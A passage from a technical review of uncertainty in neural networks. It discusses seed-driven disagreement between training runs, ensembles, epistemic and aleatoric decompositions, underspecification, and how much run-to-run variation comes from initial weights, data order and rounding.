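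*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some predictions depended on the seed in every medical dataset and network design it covered, though the extent varied widely. It proposes using this instability to filter out unreliable predictions. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Cooper and colleagues showed that a classifier's apparent fairness can be misleading once arbitrary decisions about individuals are considered, and Ganesh and colleagues traced substantial variation in group fairness measures to randomness in training.

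A person often makes the final decision and could reduce the effect or pass it on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment on this question in selective college admissions. Reviewers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, so any systematic difference in outcomes must come from the choice of model.

A decision can depend on the seed even when epistemic uncertainty is low. If a clinic treats everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 50%, networks that estimate 49% and 51% lead to opposite decisions, although their estimates are nearly equal. Networks that estimate 60% and 95% lead to the same decision, although their estimates differ far more. Conflicting decisions are a good reason to worry that patients are being treated arbitrarily, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the variance of the estimated probabilities.

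### Whether disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement carries information of its own. They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They then compared ordinary test images with shifted ones, which showed the same classes but came from other collections or had artificial defects such as blur. For each prediction, they measured

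U = 1 − Σ pₖ²

which is zero when one class has all the probability. Adding up the variance formula for classes from earlier gives

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + variance between members

The variance was higher on shifted images, as earlier studies had found, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared shifted and familiar images with the same average U. The expected variance was nearly identical, with differences that were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. If disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, the shifted images should have produced more variance. In a separate check, exact Bayesian inference did give this extra variance on shifted data. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior, and they advise caution in using ensembles to separate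 epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The result is strong evidence against treating disagreement as an independent detector of shifted data, at least for shifts of this kind. Disagreement can still add information about individual images. Suppose two photographs both have an average U of 0.3, but the variance between members is 0.02 for one and 0.15 for the other. The averaged predictions then have a U of 0.32 and 0.45, so the ensemble is less certain about the second photograph only because its members disagree more. The comparison by Abe and colleagues is also limited to shifted images from classes that the networks had learned. It does not cover images from outside those classes, such as the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues had tested disagreement.

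Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could replace an ensemble, comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as the correlation between two equally good ensembles.

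For this score, the variance between members equals the average gain from combining them, so Abe and colleagues interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a larger network would improve the prediction. This weakens the case for ensembles, but disagreement may still count as epistemic, because any error that a better model can remove is epistemic by definition. The finding suggests that a larger network may remove this error without more data.

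*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) supports this interpretation with an analysis of random-feature models, in which the inner weights keep their random initial values and training adjusts only the last layer. Without a penalty on the weights, an infinite ensemble of large enough models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members measures their expected difference from that wider model, and it matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under strong assumptions of independence.

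Abe and colleagues also tested the reputation of ensembles for coping well with shifted data, comparing them with 137 individual networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted images equally well for individual networks and ensembles, so an ensemble did better on shifted images only to the extent that its accuracy on ordinary images would suggest. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions, because a single network of equal quality is not always easy to find.

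### Runs that differ on unfamiliar data

The seed may hardly affect accuracy when the test images come from the same source as the training images, as they usually do, but it can matter more when they come from a different source. When Jordan tested the thousand ImageNet networks on sketches, the estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary images.

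D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call training *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors on 50,000 images could account for no more than about 0.2 points of that 2.4, so the networks differed in how well they handled pixelation. Their accuracy on ordinary images was of almost no use in predicting which would do best on the pixelated ones.

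D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the test with 30 larger BiT networks, which started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning.

| Networks | Images | Error rate | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
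| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |

ObjectNet covers only some of the ImageNet classes, but this explains only part of the increase. On ordinary images of those classes, disagreement was 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT.

The same problem appeared in medical systems. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between networks on these images than on the standard test set. Two networks had nearly identical calibration for each of the four familiar cameras, meaning that their probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. On the new camera, their calibration differed markedly, so at least one of them must have given misleading probabilities. Tests on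 the familiar cameras did not reveal this. Ten networks for skin conditions also seemed to vary more in accuracy for one skin type than chance would explain, but this evidence was weaker.

Another test used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. The records include the times when doctors ordered blood tests, which depend partly on hospital routine. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, and many predictions crossed the alert threshold as a result. For two networks that differed only in their seed, most of these crossings occurred for different patients or at different times. One network was also far more sensitive to the altered records than the other.

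D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on this task, but they picked up stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between their judgements about professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected it.

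These results are a good reason to compare several runs on data from the setting where people will use the network. They do not contradict the main finding of Abe and colleagues, because D'Amour and colleagues did not check whether the networks' own uncertainty rose along with their disagreement. Agreement between runs also does not show that a network is safe to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. If such marks help in the training data, every run may learn to use them, in which case all the runs will fail on patients without marks.

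### Estimating the error rate without labels

Researchers can also use disagreement to estimate how often a network is wrong without knowing the right answers. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different initial weights or a different data order. They counted how often the two networks in a pair gave different answers to new images. In principle, two networks with an error rate of 10% could disagree on 0% to 20% of images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house-number images, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Disagreement also tracked small changes in error when Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth or batch size of the networks.

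They explain this by the calibration of the ensemble. Suppose that for a certain group of images, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The same sum gives the chance that two runs disagree, because one must answer "cat" and the other "dog". In general, if qₖ is the share of runs that choose class k, both rates equal the average of Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ). Jordan used a similar argument to show that calibrated runs must vary in their test scores. With two classes and no real differences in quality between runs, the variance of these scores is the error rate divided by 2n. This formula closely matched the results on 511 artificial two-class tasks.

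Jiang and colleagues found that the estimate also worked for some shifted data. They trained each network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in all but three combinations.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the explanation is circular in practice, because checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. Assuming that calibration carries over from the old data is risky. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on ordinary test images, and worsened further on shifted ones. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration argument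 does not explain.

Disagreement between runs can greatly understate how often networks are wrong. In the ImageNet results from D'Amour and colleagues, the disagreement rate on ObjectNet was 31% lower than the error rate for the ResNet-50 networks and 47% lower for the BiT networks. Disagreement still correctly indicated that both groups performed worse on ObjectNet than on ordinary images.

The method also does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. If half the patients with a certain test result have a disease, and half the runs predict the disease for each of these patients, the disagreement rate matches the error rate of 50%. But that error comes from noise in the outcome, and no amount of data would reduce it. Kirsch and Gal therefore describe the disagreement rate as a measure of total uncertainty.

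They also show that the theorem holds for a single network. If its probabilities are calibrated for every class, the average of 1 − Σ pₖ² over the inputs equals the error rate of answers drawn at random from those probabilities. One network can therefore, in theory, provide the same information as many, but in practice individual networks tend to be overconfident, and averages over several runs are usually better calibrated.

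## The view that two categories are too few

The three views so far differ on whether disagreement between runs is epistemic. Other researchers doubt that this question has a single answer, because people use each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues make this argument in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and propose a replacement for the two-way split.

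### Seven quantities with two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues found four quantities that go by the name of aleatoric uncertainty:

- the uncertainty a model would still have after training on unlimited data
- the spread of outcomes in the process that produced the training data
- the spread of outcomes in the process that produces the test data
- the average entropy of the individual predictions, as in the standard formula for ensembles

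They found three for epistemic uncertainty:

- the fall in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring
- the entropy of the distribution over the weights
- mutual information

These quantities can differ widely. If junior doctors label a hospital's training scans and a panel of specialists labels the test scans, the training labels will be noisier than the test labels. If the model is also too simple for the task, it will stay more uncertain than it should be even with unlimited scans. The weights can be very uncertain even when the predictions are not, because many settings of the weights give the same function.

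A statement that holds for one quantity may therefore fail for another with the same name. For example, a common claim is that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase far from the training data. This is reasonable for the noise in the outcomes, which does not depend on which data were sampled. But a network's estimate of that noise can take any value far from the training data.

### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

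The replacement starts from a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing an outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) records how bad each combination would be. The person's beliefs about z are a distribution p(z), such as a network's prediction. The best action a* is the one with the lowest average loss under these beliefs, and the uncertainty is that lowest average:

uncertainty = average of ℓ(a*, z) over p(z)

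Variance and entropy are both special cases. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the average loss is

average of (a − z)² = variance of z + (a − mean of z)²

The best action is to name the mean, which leaves the variance. If the action is to report a distribution q and the loss is −log q(z), the average loss is

−Σ p(z) log q(z) = entropy of p + Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p

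The divergence is zero when q equals p, so the best report is the honest one, and the entropy remains.

Other decisions lead to other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 10 to leaving a sick patient untreated and 2 to treating a healthy one. If uncertainty is measured by the expected loss of the better choice, it is highest at a disease risk of one in six, where either choice has an expected loss of 1.67. At a risk of 50%, treating has an expected loss of only 1, so the clinic's uncertainty is lower, although variance and entropy are at their highest. On this account, the decision determines whether variance, entropy or another measure is correct.

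Uncertainty in this sense is the expected loss under a model's own predictions, which can differ from its actual loss. A network that assigns 99% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a dog has almost no uncertainty but a large loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking predictions against real outcomes.

To define reducible uncertainty, they compare the uncertainty now with the average uncertainty after collecting more data. With unlimited data,

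reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after unlimited data

The result depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected. It does not require a posterior or even several networks. A particular batch can also raise the uncertainty, for instance by contradicting what the model had learned.

A coin shows how this differs from the usual formula. An observer who considers every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 50%, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, unlimited flips will lower the entropy to 0.325, so 0.368 is reducible. If the coin is fair, the entropy will stay at 0.693, so none is reducible. Mutual information is 0.193 in both cases, because it averages over all the biases the observer considers possible. It estimates the reducible part, but the estimate can be poor when there is little data. Bickford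 Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind even in simple models that allow exact calculation, though the errors shrank as observations increased from 1 to 1,000.

Depeweg and colleagues had found that mutual information works well for choosing new training data. This may be because, in the same simple models, it was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters than of how far predictive uncertainty would eventually fall. Someone choosing the next few measurements mainly needs to know how much they would reveal. In some experiments on choosing data, mutual information led to better predictions than total entropy did, although total entropy was closer to the eventual fall in uncertainty.

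Bickford Smith and colleagues treat training as a fixed rule that takes data and a seed and returns a prediction, and they count the seed as part of the data. The expected reduction in uncertainty is therefore an average over possible new data and possible seeds. This is convenient for predicting the overall effect of retraining on a larger dataset, but it merges the data variability and procedural variability that Huang and colleagues had separated.

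Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, keep the same starting point but treat the dataset and the seed as separate sources of randomness. They show that disagreement splits into a data part and a procedural part for any strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error.

### What a measure of ignorance should do

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, keep the two categories but question the entropy formulas. They consider a learner with a belief Q, a distribution over the class probabilities that might be true. For a coin, Q is a distribution over the chance of heads. They propose six conditions, numbered from zero, for measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty:

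- A0: None of the three is ever negative.
- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero if Q puts all its weight on one set of class probabilities.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform.
- A3: Spreading Q out without moving its mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
- A4: Moving the mean of Q towards equal class probabilities, with no other change, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
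- A5: Moving Q without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information fails A2, the requirement that complete ignorance score highest. For a learner with a uniform belief about a coin's bias, mutual information is 0.28 bits (the 0.193 nats above) and the average entropy is 0.72 bits. A second learner knows that the coin lands the same way every time, but not which way. For this learner, the average entropy is zero and mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

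The example also shows that two of the conditions conflict. We can turn the uniform belief into the second learner's belief by drawing a chance of heads from it, flipping a coin with that chance once, and replacing the chance with 1 for heads or 0 for tails. This spreads the belief out without moving its mean, so the strict version of A3 requires the second learner to have more epistemic uncertainty. A2 rules this out, so no measure can fully satisfy both conditions, though each reflects a plausible idea of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information violates A3 as well. However, spreading a belief around a fixed mean leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the average entropy, so mutual information rises as A3 requires.

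Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the difference between them, which is meant to be the aleatoric part, is zero even if the outcomes are very noisy. They suggest reading the difference as a lower bound on the noise.

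### Whether the two estimates differ in practice

A flawed formula might still separate the two kinds of uncertainty well enough to be useful. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this with nineteen methods on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve methods, including deep ensembles, produce a range of predictions for each image, whose uncertainty the entropy formula can split. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by the aleatoric estimate and again by the epistemic estimate. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

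On ImageNet, the correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. A user who sent an expert the images with the highest epistemic estimates would thus send nearly the same images as one who went by the aleatoric estimates. Abe and colleagues similarly found that the variance between ensemble members largely follows the members' own uncertainty.

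Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because both kinds of uncertainty should be higher for ambiguous images. ImageNet contains relatively few of these, so a network has less experience with them. To find out how much correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues used images that several people had labelled and took the spread of the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the networks' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45, so they attribute the rest of the correlation between the estimates to the formulas.

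That limit may be too low, because the human labels are an imprecise measure. Even when Mucsányi and colleagues picked the best available estimate from each method, nearly all the correlations with the labels were between 0.37 and 0.46. An epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 therefore correlates with the labels about as well as estimates chosen to do so. If noise in the labels lowers all these correlations, the unavoidable correlation could be well above 0.45.

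Mucsányi and colleagues did find a correlation of only 0.15 between one pair of estimates, the uncertainty of an ordinary single network and that given by the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting images with artificial defects, and its estimates were unrelated to disagreement among the human labellers.

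The pair shows that separate estimates are possible, but its success is narrow. The researchers had tuned the Mahalanobis method to defects of the exact severity tested, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. It also could not predict which ordinary images the network would get wrong. A random number would have a low correlation with the aleatoric estimate too, so each estimate must also be useful for its own task. Neither estimate in this pair uses disagreement between runs.

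### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Whether an uncertainty estimate responds to the right cause can be tested by changing the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty, or the noise, which should mainly affect aleatoric uncertainty. Correlation across a fixed set of images cannot show this.

Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on different shares of CIFAR-10. The table gives the entropy estimates on a scale from 0 to 1.

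| Share of the training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The aleatoric estimate fell by more than 90%, even though the photographs were equally ambiguous throughout. At 1% of the data, when the networks had learned least, the formula attributed three quarters of the uncertainty to noise. The epistemic estimate even rose when the data increased from 1% to 2%.

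The size of the epistemic estimate also depended heavily on the method. With 1% of a set of handwritten digits, a ten-network ensemble gave 0.017, while the Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a bell curve centred on those of a single trained network, gave 0.77. At most one of these figures can be a good measure of how much the data left unknown.

de Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, turned this kind of test into a score. They used two image datasets, a table of measurements on wines, and recordings of brain activity. In one experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. In another, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. They then measured how closely each estimate followed the accuracy of the network, using the correlation between accuracy and confidence (the negative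 of the uncertainty).

With less data, confidence based on the epistemic estimate should fall with accuracy, giving a correlation of 1, while confidence based on the aleatoric estimate should be uncorrelated with accuracy. With shuffled labels, these targets are swapped. The Disentanglement Error measures how far the four correlations are from their targets. The published formula adds the four distances, but the published scores are too low to be sums and appear to be averages.

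If so, a method must score below 0.5 to show that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A method that gave the same estimate under both names, and followed accuracy perfectly, would score exactly 0.5, because it would be off by 1 on two of the targets and by 0 on the others. Deep ensembles with the entropy formula had the best average of the eight combinations tested, at 0.41. They scored between 0.34 and 0.36 on the three easier datasets, where they separated the two kinds somewhat, and 0.58 on the brain recordings, the hardest dataset, where they did not separate them at all.

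The results are more favourable to the epistemic estimate than to the aleatoric one. When the amount of data changed, the ensembles' epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When labels were shuffled, the correlation for epistemic estimates from the entropy formula was about 0.6 instead of zero. The 0.6 may exaggerate the problem, because correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, and these estimates stayed fairly low on CIFAR-10.

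The aleatoric estimate again changed with the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10 it usually rose as the set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall. The length of training probably explains the difference. Wimmer and colleagues capped training at 200 passes through the data, whatever its size, so networks with little data took few steps and their predictions stayed uncertain on all inputs. de Jong and colleagues noticed this and trained for proportionally more passes when there was less data. Networks that train for a long time on few examples tend to memorise them and become overconfident, which lowers the aleatoric estimate even though the noise in the data has not changed.

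Another experiment tested whether the ensemble was more uncertain about images from a CIFAR-10 class left out of its training data. The epistemic estimate scored 0.70 and the aleatoric estimate 0.69, where guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement between runs provided almost no information here beyond the average entropy of the members.

### Questions with several right answers

Questions put to language models can be ambiguous or have several right answers, a difficulty that seldom arises with image classifiers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that existing methods work best when each question is clear and has one right answer. A well-informed model asked to name a French river may give a different correct answer each time, which methods based on consistency wrongly count as ignorance. An ambiguous question has the opposite effect. A model asked when "the war" ended may settle on one war and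 answer confidently, so its estimated uncertainty is lower than for questions it gets wrong. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), which *ProbabilityBench* (2026) cites, likewise concludes that uncertainty estimates for language models fail under ambiguity.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) comes closer to finding two useful signals. It compares an aleatoric score for a language model's answers with an epistemic score based on disagreement between models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, the wrong ones had significantly higher epistemic scores than the right ones. Disagreement could therefore reveal some of a model's confident errors. The difference in epistemic scores was smaller among answers with higher aleatoric scores.

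This is good evidence that disagreement between models can add information where a single model looks confident, but it is weaker evidence about initial weights. Separate language models usually differ in training data and design, so they are less likely to share a mistake than two runs of the same network on the same data.

### Reducible by what?

Many definitions call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" without saying what would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small example why this matters. All the training data come from situation A, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In situation B, the outcome is always heads or always tails, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. For a prediction in situation B, mutual information is 0.693 nats. Collecting more examples from A never changes this value, but a single observation from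 B reduces it to zero.

So epistemic uncertainty cannot be both mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training example in 10,000 came from a noisy version of B, a dataset of 1,000 examples would be almost as uninformative as one drawn from a source with no such examples.

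Young also proves that disagreement between networks can miss this uncertainty completely. Some networks learn to make the ideal Bayesian prediction by training on many datasets. In situation B, that prediction is 50%, and well-trained members all give it, so the entropy formula classes all 0.693 nats as aleatoric. In experiments with such networks, the ensemble's estimate of this uncertainty fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true value did not change. For models that fit one dataset exactly, Young derives a variance between members that depends on what remains of the initial weights after training and on the scale the designer chose for them, much as in the earlier one-point example.

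Alamri and colleagues generalise the point by asking which resource would reduce a given uncertainty. More data, more computation and a richer class of models each remove different errors. They trained networks on an artificial two-class problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. Wider networks removed the excess uncertainty, but more data would not have, so a user might have mistaken it for noise.

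Wide networks trained on only 200 examples were overconfident. In a related experiment, more data made the networks less certain and brought them closer to the truth. Uncertainty estimates can therefore rise as a network improves, so a fall in them is not a reliable sign of learning.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders of the distinction reply that these results discredit only formulas. In a 2026 paper that Alamri and colleagues quote, Sale and colleagues argue that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

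The experiments support this reply. A critic who says that an ensemble's estimate of noise wrongly includes uncertainty from a shortage of data must already distinguish between the two. De Jong and colleagues could design their tests only because shuffling labels, which changes the true distribution of outcomes, is a different intervention from removing examples, which changes how much anyone knows about that distribution.

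The distinction also matters for decisions. If a network is unsure about a scan because it has seen few similar ones, a specialist or a better model may be able to diagnose it. If the scan is compatible with two diagnoses, nobody can tell which is right without another test. Someone who knows only the total uncertainty cannot tell whether to refer the scan or order another test.

The main argument against using only two categories is that researchers disagree about what separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, lists nine schools of thought. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of a given type cannot remove, so they would count the excess uncertainty of a narrow network as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic because a wider network would remove it.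 The schools also disagree about the coin that always lands the same way. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between hypotheses, and close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data lay nearby.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric", but they ask researchers to say what they mean by them each time and to begin with a task, such as deciding when a system should decline to answer. One approach they describe first checks whether an input is too far from the training data and then whether the classifier is unsure. Either check can block the answer, and nobody needs to decide which one is epistemic. For language, they point to Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources of uncertainty, none of which fits neatly into either category.

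Defining epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of p(y|x), as the first section does, settles much of this dispute. Under that definition, Young's uncertainty about situation B and the excess uncertainty of a narrow network are both epistemic, although the resource needed to remove it can vary from case to case. The critics have a stronger case about measurement. The distinction depends on the true distribution, which the members of an ensemble only estimate, so no formula applied to their predictions alone can guarantee the correct split. Geometry may also limit how independently the two estimates can vary, as a later section explains.

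### Disagreement without the two-way split

Someone who drops the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can still measure disagreement between training runs, but must say what the measurement is for. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 30%, and two runs estimate it at 90% and 10%. A clinic that picks one of the runs at random has an expected squared error of (0.36 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.20 in its risk estimate. The variance between the runs is 0.16, so disagreement accounts for four fifths of that error.

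If the clinic uses the average of 50% instead, the squared error is only 0.04. The variance of 0.16 is now part of the uncertainty that the average expresses, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The true noise is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the average slightly overstates it. Alamri and colleagues describe this change in the variance's role in general terms. Whether or not the clinic uses the average, the variance does not include the remaining error of 0.04, which the clinic can discover only from patients' outcomes.

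Each other possible use of disagreement between runs then needs its own experiment. To test whether disagreement identifies patients for whom more data would help, a researcher could train on half the records, note which held-out patients the runs disagree on, add the other half, and check whether predictions improved most for those patients. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend targeting the effect of a finite amount of data, because nobody can observe what unlimited data would do. The researcher would not have to decide whether the disagreement was epistemic, but would have to repeat the training with several seeds to check that the improvement came from the new records.

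## How much run-to-run variation comes from the initial weights

Ordinary runs differ in several random choices, so researchers need special experiments to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the initial weights. The views above depend on the answer. The distribution of initial weights acts somewhat like a prior if those weights determine which solution a run reaches. But if any small disturbance has the same effect, the initial weights are only one of several ways to make runs differ.

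### Isolating one source of randomness

Besides the initial weights, most training runs have up to four other sources of randomness. The program shuffles the examples, often before every pass through the data. Data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring photographs. Dropout switches off a new random set of units at each step. Finally, computers round to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, which can vary between runs. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

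Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that this changed the output of one operation by 0.003%. Programmers can't control the effect with a seed, but they can switch it off, which slows the operations by roughly 15%. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, list other sources of variation in large systems, including software that picks its algorithms by timing them and machines that send their updates at irregular moments. Even with the same seed, their runs of a program that learns Go took quite different numbers of passes to reach the same standard.

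Researchers isolate one source of variation by giving each source its own seed, then changing one seed while holding the others constant. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks from different initial weights, using the same images in the same order with the same alterations, on hardware set to round identically. They measured how much test accuracy varied and how often two networks chose different classes for the same image, then repeated the procedure for each of the other sources.

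### Conflicting results

In the experiments by Fort and colleagues described earlier, the initial weights caused more variation between runs than the data order did. The data order added more variation at higher learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. Jordan points out that Fort and colleagues got their result with a learning rate below the best value.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation on five tasks, with 200 runs for each source. Jordan cites this work as finding a larger effect for data order than for initial weights, as do Banerjee and colleagues. The paper's introduction suggests this, but its results section describes the two effects on test performance as "on par". Three of the five tasks started from pretrained networks, so probably only the newly added parts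 had random initial weights.

In the same study, resampling the data caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. But each resampling also changed the test examples, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that the limited number of test examples could explain the resulting variance well. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about data variability in the sense used here, and poor evidence against Jain and Bates's finding that seeds mattered more than reweighting the training set.

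The clearest evidence that data order matters comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who trained small networks to separate vehicles from animals, with 200 networks per setting. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.55 when only the data order varied and 0.56 when both did. Independent errors on the 8,000 test images could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.32 points, so some data orders led to networks that really were worse. The worst network was 87.9% accurate when the order varied and 90.4% accurate when only the initial weights did.

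One possible reason is that these networks trained with small batches and a fixed learning rate, so the last few batches could still change the weights noticeably. Only runs with the same data order end on the same batches. Summers and Dinneen lowered the learning rate towards zero by the end of training, as did Jordan, which should reduce this effect.

Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between the sources. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, with these results:

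| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

A small language network showed the same pattern. Two networks chose different next words 17.3% of the time when only the initial weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar random operations varied, and 17.4% when both did.

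### Tiny differences grow during training

The last row of the table helps explain the others. For each of these runs, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight at random and changed it by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy after one pass through the data was 25.6% without the change and 25.7% with it. After three passes, it was 30.9% without the change and 41.3% with it. Both networks ended at about 90%, but two networks that differ by such a change typically disagree on more than a tenth of the test images.

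A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two runs differ by a small amount δ in one direction, and that the loss has curvature c in that direction. Their gradients then differ by about cδ, so after one step with learning rate η the difference is

new δ = (1 − ηc) × δ

In a valley, c is positive, and the difference shrinks unless the steps are so large that they overshoot. On a ridge, c is negative and the difference grows. If ηc is −0.06, the difference grows by 6% per step, or almost 40 million times over 300 steps, which is about how many steps the networks in this experiment took in their first three passes. Growth slows once the runs are heading for different solutions, because they can hardly become more different than two unrelated runs. A large initial difference and a tiny one can therefore lead to the same amount of disagreement.

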